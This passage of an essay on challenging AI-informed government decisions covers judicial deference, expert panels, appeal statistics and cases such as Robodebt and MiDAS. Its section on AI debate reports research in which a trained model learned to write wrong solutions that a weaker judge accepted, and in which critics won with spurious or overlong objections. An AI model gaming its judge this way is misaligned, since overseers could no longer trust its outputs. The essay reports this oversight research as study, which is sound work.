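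Judges have nevertheless become very reluctant to question an agency's science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, while admitting that water might one day get in. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this assumption by eight votes to none in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). It said that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". It also gave the narrower reasons that the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and made other figures in the same table deliberately pessimistic.

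Courts would probably treat a forecast of deaths from flooding in fifty years the same way. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025), they reject an agency's choice of model only when the model has no rational relationship to the data. In 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies on what a law means, which gives agencies a reason to present their choices as technical. A minister could be tempted to describe the discount rate as technical too.

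The Harvard paper argues that agencies should have to earn this deference. It proposes that courts ask whether a decision calls for expertise, whether the agency still has the experts and consulted them, whether it had scientific grounds for departing from their advice, and whether anyone can trace its reasoning. Staff cuts can leave an agency without the experts it needs. The EPA, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would lose more than 3,700 staff, almost 23 per cent of the total. An agency that relies on a model none of its staff can follow would find these questions hard to answer. It could still claim expertise in testing such models, but it would have to show the tests.

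So far the Supreme Court has moved towards more deference. In May 2025 it ruled unanimously that a lower court had not deferred enough to the agency that assessed the environmental effects of a railway in Utah (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Courts had long deferred to agencies on scientific predictions in such assessments, but Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the ruling extends substantial deference to almost every decision an agency makes in preparing them, including what to cover.

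A court that defers to an agency can accept a very wide range of answers. In 2020 the head of the EPA kept the annual limit for fine soot at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, giving weight to the average pollution level across the relevant studies, which was 13.5. In 2024 his successor cut the limit to 9, just below the lowest average level in any of the key American studies, which was 9.3. He had some newer studies, but he also weighed the older ones differently. The D.C. Circuit upheld the lower limit in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), while accepting that the evidence could have supported others. By then the EPA had a new head and was asking the court to strike the limit down, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and ignored the costs when it set the limit.

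The judges in the soot case did not have to decide which administrator had read the science better. Deference settles who decides, so a forum can resolve a dispute without following it. These cases apply directly to the flood plan because they are about general rules. But if a court would uphold any answer between 9 and 12, a challenger who thinks the right answer is 10 is unlikely to win, so the decision is hardly contestable.

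Judges find it easier to rule on what officials asked an AI system to do than on how the system works. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff gave ChatGPT descriptions of the grants and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They adopted its answers as the reasons for cancelling. The government argued that the exchange had merely provided context. In May 2026 a federal court held that the classifications were the government's own and that the cancellations were unconstitutional. The judge did not need to know how ChatGPT worked, because the question and the answers were in plain English.

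The same approach would let a forum examine the flood model's value weights and training goal, which people chose and can state, but it would not show whether the forecast of 30 lives was any good. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) notes that scholars who worried about judges' ability to review agencies' reasoning had always assumed that humans did the reasoning.

### A court of scientists, and scientists in court

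Scientists could decide technical disputes that judges cannot follow. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran a research laboratory in Massachusetts, proposed an institution in which advocates for each side of a technical dispute would argue before neutral scientists, who would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to politicians. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended trying the idea.

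Nobody ever set up a full science court. *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* reports that the Department of Energy used a similar procedure in spring 1977 to compare designs for fusion power, but that a proposal to use one in a dispute over the route of a Minnesota power line failed. Scientists were lukewarm and the idea had little political support. Mazur, who had worked on the science court proposal, recalls in *The Science Court* that the name caused trouble almost from the start because it reminded people of the authorities who had ruled against Galileo. Mazur says the purpose was the opposite, to make the scientific basis of policy as objective as possible.

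Even with a better name, it would still have been hard to separate facts from values. The two EPA administrators gave different answers to "What level of soot is harmful?" partly because they differed over how cautious to be, even though it sounds like a question for scientists. For the flood plan, a panel could rule on whether the river records were accurate, but it would be making policy if it also ruled on how much evidence the government needs before taking 80 million from a town.

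Ordinary courts can use scientists for narrower tasks. American federal judges may appoint their own expert witnesses, although they seldom do. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of claims that silicone breast implants had caused disease, appointed a panel of four scientists. They reported in 1998 that the research did not establish a link. Like a policy dispute, the claims depended on a general question whose answer affected thousands of people. Swedish land and environment courts go further and seat technically trained judges beside legally trained ones.

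Australian courts often hear opposing experts together. The experts first meet and write down where they agree and disagree, then give evidence side by side and question one another. This would suit the dispute over the flood plan, because the agency's modeller and the town's hydrologist might agree on most of the data and leave the tribunal with two or three real disagreements to decide. A single court-appointed expert can have too much influence, since a judge who can't follow the evidence has little basis for rejecting the expert's advice. All of these experts could say what tests the model should have passed, even though none of them could explain its method.

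### Two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides

AI researchers face a more extreme version of the judge's problem, because they want people to supervise systems that may become more capable than any expert. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds. A less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, then picks the winner. They hoped that a judge who could not find a false step alone would recognise it when an opponent pointed it out. If so, a system trained to win debates would learn to argue honestly.

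In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it did not help consistently when everyone had the same information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions where most people start out ignorant or mistaken. They prepared 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. Across the human experiments, 507 people acted as judges, and about half began with a false belief about the wider topic. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

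| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after questioning one AI advocate | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people casting weighted votes after a debate | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but they were still wrong about four times in ten, when guessing would have been wrong half the time. The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could be chance, but debate still didn't reliably help the AI judges, so a government could not assume that a cheap AI tribunal would benefit from hearing both sides.

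How a panel reaches its decision also seems to matter. In AI panels of similar judges, a minority that started out right gave up its answer more often than a minority that started out wrong corrected its own. In diverse panels, the opposite happened. If people behave the same way, that is a reason to choose tribunal members with different backgrounds and to record each member's view before they confer.

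A hearing in which only the flood agency can afford a powerful AI system would resemble the single-advocate condition, which did not help people. Stronger systems may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with a single AI advocate as it grew stronger, and so became less accurate. So the case for giving the town a comparable system becomes stronger as AI improves.

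Another risk is that systems trained to win debates learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this with hard mathematics problems. They trained a model to produce solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, would accept. It learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that attacked each solution before the judge ruled. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones then held roughly steady for much longer.

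Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic and 72.6 per cent without one. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because in practice nobody would have the answers needed to tell when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to deceive it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this.

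These gains depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault. A tribunal that set a page limit would face the same trade-off. In a similar experiment, also from 2026, Wells and co-authors found that the critic learned to win with spurious objections even though the solver's accuracy improved.

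An argument can also be too tangled for a judge to check, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose the agency's AI system defends its forecast in 500 steps, one of which is wrong. The town's system has good reason to doubt the conclusion but can't find the bad step. If the judge has time to check 20 steps chosen at random, she has a 4 per cent chance of finding it. She can't reject every argument of that length, because a sound forecast might need as many steps. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because the honest side can repeat the whole computation.

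In 2025, Brown-Cohen and co-authors proposed a remedy in which one system divides a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. That work is theoretical. A separate experiment that year compared four kinds of contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger system. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate gave the supervisor the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but in all four kinds the supervisor succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

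All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed the answers to score the judges. Debate might therefore help a tribunal decide whether the model undercounts deaths in basement flats. It could also bring out arguments about the discount rate, but nobody could score a judge's choice of rate.

### A forum that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose a tribunal hears 1,000 challenges, and 5 per cent of the challenged conclusions are wrong. If the tribunal decides correctly in 80 per cent of cases, for wrong and sound conclusions alike, it overturns 40 of the 50 wrong conclusions and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 230 conclusions it overturns, about 17 per cent, are wrong.

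In general, if *p* is the share of challenged conclusions that are wrong and *a* is the forum's accuracy, the share of successful challenges that are correct is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

| Challenged conclusions that are wrong | Wrong ones overturned | Sound ones overturned | Successful challenges that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
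| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

In every row the tribunal leaves 200 mistakes because it errs in a fifth of all cases, but the top row had only 50 mistakes before the tribunal ruled. A tribunal like this that replaces the government's conclusion with its own does more good than harm only when more than one in five challenged conclusions is wrong. A successful challenge therefore deserves less trust when the government has checked its analysis well beforehand.

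A real forum could be less accurate than this. The people in the debate experiment were right 57.6 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, even if 30 per cent of challenged conclusions were wrong, only about 37 per cent of successful challenges would be correct. But those people read a few hundred words about an unfamiliar subject, and a tribunal with several weeks and its own experts should do better.

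A well-designed process can make up for much of a forum's weakness. The next table returns to the case where 50 of 1,000 challenged conclusions are wrong. If nobody heard the challenges, those 50 mistakes would stand.

| Arrangement | Wrong ones overturned | Sound ones overturned | Successful challenges that are correct | Mistakes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hearing for everyone | 40 | 190 | 17% | 200 |
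| Screening before the hearing | 36 | 21 | 63% | 35 |
| A heavier burden of proof | 25 | 19 | 57% | 44 |
| A second hearing of every reversal | 32 | 38 | 46% | 56 |
| A second hearing for every challenger who loses | 48 | 342 | 12% | 344 |

The screening row assumes that a preliminary check lets through 45 of the 50 wrong conclusions and 105 of the sound ones, so 30 per cent of the cases the tribunal hears involve a real mistake. For the flood plan, someone could rerun the model with the alleged error corrected and see whether the recommendation changed. The check should require only a serious possibility of error, Huang and Grote's triggering standard, because residents could hardly prove their case before the hearing. Even a good check turns away some people who are right, in this example five of the 50.

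The burden of proof is how strong a case the challenger must make to win. Under the table's assumptions, a tribunal that sets a heavier burden overturns half of the wrong conclusions and 2 per cent of the sound ones. American deference to agencies works this way. It protects sound decisions from confused judges, but more bad ones survive, and officials have less to fear from a challenge. A compromise would require the government to prove its model reliable once the residents have shown a serious possibility of error, since the government has the data and the money for tests. It should not have to explain a method that nobody can explain, because it would then lose every case, however good the model was.

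Second hearings can help or harm, depending on who gets them. If a fresh panel reviews every reversal, a sound conclusion is overturned only when both panels make the same mistake, but if every losing challenger can try again, a sound conclusion that survives the first hearing can still be wrongly overturned at the second. Letting only the government appeal would be unfair to the residents, so a better rule might allow either side a second hearing if it has new evidence or can point to a specific error in the ruling. The figures also assume that the panels err independently, which is unlikely if both read the same mistaken report.

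The remedy for a successful challenge matters as much as how often challenges succeed. If the tribunal moved the 80 million back to the town and was wrong, people on the coast could die. If it ordered independent re-verification instead, the same mistake would cost perhaps half a million and cause a delay of several months. So a weak forum can safely order many rechecks but should rarely substitute its own answer.

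Auditors cannot work out *p* or *a* from the success rate alone. In the first example, 23 per cent of challenges succeed, and most of those successes are mistakes. Auditors could estimate both values for a benefits tribunal from a sample of its cases, but not for a court that hears one flood case in ten years. A government could still test a proposed panel beforehand by giving it past disputes whose answers later became clear.

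### What makes a review more than theatre

A forum that decides accurately can still be the charade Leventhal warned of if it lacks the authority to hear the case, the material it needs, or the power to act on its findings.

The forum's authority to hear the case should come from the law, not from the body under review. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but argues that they cannot show why the company should hold the power to moderate. Meta has agreed to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it may reject the Board's advice on the company's rules. The town would need a binding ruling on the rule, because that is what its complaint is about.

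A forum with its own authority can also continue when the government changes sides. In the soot case, the EPA and its challengers ended up asking for the same result, but health groups and several states had joined the case to argue against it, and the D.C. Circuit still examined their arguments. A flood tribunal should hear from people on the coast, in case a new minister prefers not to defend the plan. But the same court put challenges to the earlier soot limit on hold at the EPA's request, extended the delay eight times, and had not decided them more than five years later. A forum therefore needs deadlines that the government can't keep postponing.

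Access to the record should allow the tribunal to demand the logs, question the officials who chose the training goal, and have its own expert run the model, not just receive the documents the government chooses to send. The judge in the grants case could identify the real reason for the cancellations because the litigation had revealed the exact question staff put to ChatGPT.

American review of policies now looks weakest in its power to order a remedy. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds an error, because the court may send the analysis back to the agency while leaving the approval in force. Builders could then finish a sea wall before anyone corrects the forecast. The tribunal should be able to suspend the spending while it waits for a new analysis, and Abiri would have it correct the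 faulty rule as well as the single outcome. Since a suspension leaves the coast exposed, it should cover only work that would be hard to undo and should end on a fixed date.

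## Who uses the right to challenge and what it corrects

A tribunal hears only the cases that people bring, so it can correct very little even if it has every power it needs. Several large appeal systems publish figures on who appeals and who wins. Most of the decisions they review concern individuals, and only some involve AI, but the figures show how people use a formal right to challenge an authority.

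### How often people appeal and how often they win

Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require approval before a patient has treatment, and some use AI to review the requests. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals, so appeals changed about 9 in every 100 refusals.

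The gap between how often people appeal and how often they win is wider for refusals of nursing care. The US health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those.

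Personal Independence Payment (PIP), Britain's main disability benefit, has a longer route for challenges. Claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider before they can go to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million first decisions in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025. For every 1,000 decisions, claimants asked for about 200 reconsiderations, which changed roughly 30 awards. They took about 70 cases to the tribunal. DWP conceded about 13 of those before a hearing, and the tribunal overturned the decision in about 30 more.

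The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. They can start with the platform's own appeal process. Users had appealed 165 million decisions this way by early 2026, and platforms had reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

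| Decisions | Share that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all these decisions that appeals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |
| Refusals of nursing care, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | About 17% |
| First PIP decisions, 2021 to 2025 | 7% | 65% of those heard | 3% at a hearing |
| Platform decisions under the EU Act | Not given | 30% | Not given |

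Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could review the content. But in 72 per cent of all its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Users therefore won 88 per cent of all decisions, but only 17 per cent of all decisions were wins that followed a review of the content. The rulings do not bind the platforms, so a user can win and stay banned, and platforms don't consistently report whether they have complied.

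The Centre judges whether a platform applied its own policies correctly, so someone who objects to the policy itself has little to gain there. The inland town's homeowners would have the same difficulty if they could appeal only against refused grants. But the platform system is closer to a challenge to public policy in one way, because people and organisations can use it without having lost an account or post of their own. About 39 per cent of eligible disputes came from those who wanted a platform to take down harmful content.

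### Why a high success rate is a poor guide

People who appeal are more likely than others to have a strong case or a determined doctor, so a 95 per cent success rate on appeal does not imply a 95 per cent error rate among all refusals. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth came close to equating the two. The patients' families alleged that an algorithm used by its subsidiary naviHealth was wrong about 90 per cent of the time, and cited the share of refusals overturned on appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions.

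Suppose an authority refuses 1,000 requests, people appeal 100 of the refusals, and the authority reverses 80. If it decided every appeal correctly, any remaining mistakes are among the 900 refusals that nobody appealed.

| Share of the other 900 that were wrong | Mistakes that stand | Share of all mistakes that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 64% |
| 20% | 180 | 31% |
| 50% | 450 | 15% |
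| 80% | 720 | 10% |

The success rate is 80 per cent in every row. To find out which row is right, somebody has to examine refusals that nobody appealed.

The HHS inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes a random sample of 250 refusals by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019 and won more than eight in ten of those appeals.

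Of 1,000 refusals in 2019, then, about 130 were wrong, and appeals reversed a little over 60. Even if every reversal corrected one of the 130, about half of the wrong refusals stood. The share left uncorrected was probably higher, because some appeals succeed when a doctor sends in a missing document, and the insurer may have been right to refuse without it.

Success rates also exaggerate the differences between kinds of care. Insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed refusals for long-term hospital care and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* notes that about a third of these patients appealed. Appeals therefore reversed about 12 to 14 per cent of all refusals for these two kinds of care,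 not far below the 17 per cent for nursing care.

When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Two other American insurance programmes, Medicaid managed care and the federal insurance marketplace, have no such automatic step. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47 per cent in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the marketplace. The 67 per cent covers fewer insurers and only non-urgent requests, so it does not show a fall from 80.7 per cent. The inspector general has suggested that insurers examine appeals more carefully when they know an independent reviewer will check the ones they reject, an effect Pettit calls inhibitory control.

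A government might base 100 policies a year on AI analysis. Suppose people challenge 10 of these and win 6 times. To estimate how many of the other 90 analyses are faulty, auditors could pick 20 of those at random and check them thoroughly. If they found serious faults in 4, the best estimate would be 18 out of 90, although the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 5 to 40. This is still better than an estimate based on the 6 wins, because groups with money at stake choose which policies to challenge.

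### Robodebt and the rulings nobody read

Individual wins can also leave the policy behind them untouched. Robodebt, the Australian system that averaged people's incomes, is the clearest example.

Suppose a student earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit for the other half. Her income for the year is 13,000. Robodebt averaged that over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned 500 in each and to have been overpaid. The department asked her to prove otherwise. If she didn't reply, it raised a debt, usually without any official looking at her case. The law did not allow debts to be calculated this way, as the department's own lawyers had advised in 2014.

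People who challenged their debts often won. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal issued 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, so a successful challenge changed one person's debt without showing others in the same position why it had succeeded.

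In March 2017 one tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that the averaging method itself was unlawful. He had sent the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of the questions. It then decided that it had no grounds to appeal, but it did not mention the ruling in later cases and kept using the method.

The department never appealed any of the adverse rulings. An appeal would have moved the dispute to a tier that usually publishes its decisions. In one case, the internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later Royal Commission's conclusion that not appealing shielded the responsible department from bad publicity.

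The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That may be true, but she could have learned what she needed to know from a count of the rulings that rejected averaging.

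Lawyers finally made the government respond by taking the issue to a court whose rulings were public. Victoria Legal Aid brought a woman's test case to the Federal Court in 2019, and the department cancelled her debt before the court could rule. In a second case, the government conceded in November 2019 that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful. A class action began the same month. The government then stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and ended the scheme in 2020, more than three years after Carney's ruling.

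The government settled the class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence not considered in that settlement. This evidence led to a new settlement of A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants.

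### When the court agrees, or nobody opens the letter

Dutch parents went to court over childcare benefits and lost. From 2004 to 2019 the tax office stopped thousands of families' benefits and ordered them to repay everything, sometimes over very small mistakes. The Council of State, which also required the government to publish the assumptions behind its nitrogen software, upheld these demands. Until October 2019 it accepted that the law left no room for partial repayment.

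DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports three criticisms of the court and the tax office. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, said the law had never required such disproportionate demands. Aleid Wolfsen, head of the data protection authority, said the court should have noticed that the cases largely concerned people with dual nationality. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, said the tax office had withheld documents. The software that selected benefit applications for closer checks also used nationality as an input, but a parent challenging her own case had little chance of finding that out.

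A low success rate for challenges can mean that an authority makes few mistakes, or that the forum hearing the challenges makes the same mistakes as the authority. An official who looked only at success rates would have found the Dutch system reassuring. The policy changed after journalists and members of parliament kept asking for documents and a parliamentary inquiry examined the affair. The government resigned in January 2021.

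In Michigan, many people accused of unemployment fraud never reached a hearing. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies in benefit claims and could issue fraud findings without human review. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

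The United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued in federal court in 2015. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to review old cases, and it found that about 93 per cent of some 22,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. State legislators also barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. A separate class action for damages went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice before the state agreed to pay $20 million in 2022.

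The 93 per cent figure comes from a review that included cases no one had appealed, so it is a far better measure of MiDAS's accuracy than the success rate of appeals. It is also a reason for caution about Pettit's virtual control, because thousands of people who did not appeal had not agreed to the decisions against them.

In all of these scandals, one faulty rule caused thousands of individual losses, and lawyers could build a case around a client who had received a letter. Nobody receives a letter about the flood plan, so lawyers would have no such client to start from. But one successful challenge to the plan would settle the matter for the whole town, whereas the 431 rulings on Robodebt settled it only for the people in those cases.

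### What people need in order to challenge a policy together

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) identifies three conditions for collective challenges: people can organise, power is divided between separate bodies, and independent sources of information exist. The paper applies these conditions to companies that develop AI, but it takes them largely from theories of democratic government, so the conditions fit public policy at least as well.

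Organising matters because most appeal procedures assume a single complainant. A debt of A$2,000 is rarely worth a lawyer's fee, but a class action spreads the fee over thousands of debts. Robodebt's victims also found one another through social media campaigns, and legal aid lawyers saw the same problem in client after client. Cohen and Suzor add that a court can intervene only where there is a legal limit to enforce. Letting more groups sue would not help the town contest the discount rate if no law governed discount rates. The residents would need to help set a rule on discount rates before the analysis.

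When power is divided, people whose challenge fails in one place can take it to another. Cohen and Suzor list the people and bodies that exposed Robodebt: complainants, journalists, a whistleblower, an ombudsman, Senate committees, class action lawyers and a Royal Commission. None would have been enough alone, and some performed badly. Cohen and Suzor argue that people in such checking roles need protection from arbitrary dismissal. According to The New Daily (2024), Carney testified that he had lost his tribunal post after ruling against the government on Robodebt five times. Other members could easily conclude that he lost it because of those rulings, though the sequence of events does not prove it.

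A formal power to act may not be enough either. Cohen and Suzor describe how OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 without giving clear and persuasive reasons, then gave way to staff and investors. A flood tribunal that suspended the plan without an explanation people could follow might be just as isolated.

In each scandal, people lacked independent information. Australians could not read the tribunal's rulings, Dutch parents could not get their files, and people in Michigan did not know how the software had judged them. A government that controls all the evidence about a policy can limit how many people discover they have a case.

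### Remedies that reach people who did not appeal

A forum can limit the harm by stopping an authority from acting on a disputed decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the agency normally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. Engineers have to build this pause into the system, because ordering it may not stop automated collection. Australian advocates described a client with a brain injury who kept getting automated calls for payment during a tribunal review, even though her file showed that recovery was on hold. Staff said they could not override the calls.

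Suspending the flood plan would need tighter limits, since a pause leaves the coast exposed.

Reopening similar cases corrects many more mistakes than appeals alone. In the example of 1,000 refusals, suppose appeals corrected 80 mistakes and 20 per cent of the 900 unappealed refusals, or 180, were also wrong. Appeals would then have corrected 31 per cent of the 260 mistakes. If the authority reviewed all 900 and found nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, it would correct another 162, raising the share corrected to 93 per cent. Appeals alone could achieve this only if nearly everyone with a good case appealed.

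Such reviews can take years. In April 2016 a British tribunal ruled for a PIP claimant in a case known as MM, and in July 2019 a Supreme Court judgment changed how DWP assesses claims. *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), the final report on DWP's exercise to apply the judgment to other claimants, covers the period to November 2025, more than nine years after the first ruling.

For the flood plan, the similar cases are other decisions that used the same model. If the town proves that the model undercounts deaths in basement flats, the government should rerun it for every district. That would sometimes take money from a place that has already begun to spend it, so it would be best for the government to do the review before the next budget and leave finished work alone.

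An authority also needs a duty to change the rule or the model, or next year's decisions will contain the same mistake. Kyrou, who was president of the Australian tribunal, described five reforms meant to create something close to this, and parliament passed them in 2024:

- The new tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems in its cases and report them to ministers.
- A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and other members must take account of its ruling in similar cases.
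- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems and report through the attorney-general to parliament.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications.

Kyrou would like to think that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. But the tribunal's president decides which cases go to the senior panel, and Kyrou accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling by offering to settle. The department did much the same in the first test case. Letting the tribunal decide the general question even after the department has settled with the individual could close this gap.

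A government can also respond to a legal defeat by changing the law. The opposition Australian Greens' press release *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* says that a later government passed a law retroactively legalising the collection of more than A$4 billion in other welfare debts. Elected politicians are entitled to change rules for the future, but changing them retroactively takes away what a successful challenger might have won.

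### Delay, money and manufactured doubt

Procedural safeguards take time, which may delay protection for the people who need it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that federal officials took more than seven years on average, and as long as 19, to issue workplace safety standards between 1981 and 2010. Workers remained exposed to hazards such as dust and chemicals during these delays. Officials and experts blamed shifting priorities, the growing number of procedural steps and the demanding review that standards face in court.

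Well-funded groups can make more use of opportunities to challenge decisions. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters (2011) studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry supplied about four-fifths of the comments on average. Public interest groups commented on about half of the rules.

The US Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. The Act is a useful test because it concerns the evidence behind policies rather than individual cases. The Government Accountability Office counted 80 substantive requests in the 2003 and 2004 fiscal years. More than half came from businesses, trade groups and other profit-making organisations.

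In an early request in 2002, growers' groups and a business-backed lobbying organisation challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's account of research linking atrazine, a common weedkiller, to hormone disruption in frogs. They argued that the agency could not rely on such findings until it had validated a test for hormone disruption. The agency took a similar position and approved atrazine for continued use in 2003. It is unclear how much the request influenced that decision, but demanding a validated test first is an effective way to delay action.

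The Act has also helped people outside industry. In 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted errors in its data on the habitat of the endangered Florida panther, after one of its own biologists and a group that supports public employees challenged the data. The Act's larger weakness is that agencies decide both the requests and the appeals themselves, with no independent forum. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a court-enforceable right to have information corrected.

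An unresolved dispute serves some challengers as well as a win. A tobacco company's internal memo from 1969 contained the line "Doubt is our product." Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking and found that 39 concluded it was not harmful. Authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those 39.

An AI model that nobody can follow would make this strategy easier. A property company that wanted the sea wall could pay people to find one odd result after another in the flood model, and the agency could not answer by explaining how the model works. It could only run more tests, which would take time. The forum could reduce the problem by making challengers disclose who paid for their evidence and show that the alleged fault might change the decision.

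However, it should not reject evidence because of who paid for it. Eisai and Pfizer wanted to sell more donepezil, but the process they forced NICE to open revealed four mistakes in its model.

### What AI-written complaints have changed so far

AI has made it much cheaper to write an objection. Several American services draft appeals against health insurers' refusals. In Britain, the service Objector, which The Guardian described in November 2025, looks for grounds to oppose a planning application and writes the objection for £45. A resident of the inland town who has a photograph of a blocked culvert could use such a tool to write a submission that cites the right regulation.

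It is hard to tell whether more people are getting a hearing as a result. People appealed 11.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and 11.5 per cent in 2024, so the early tools made no visible difference. For 2025, insurers had to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded but not the number of appeals.

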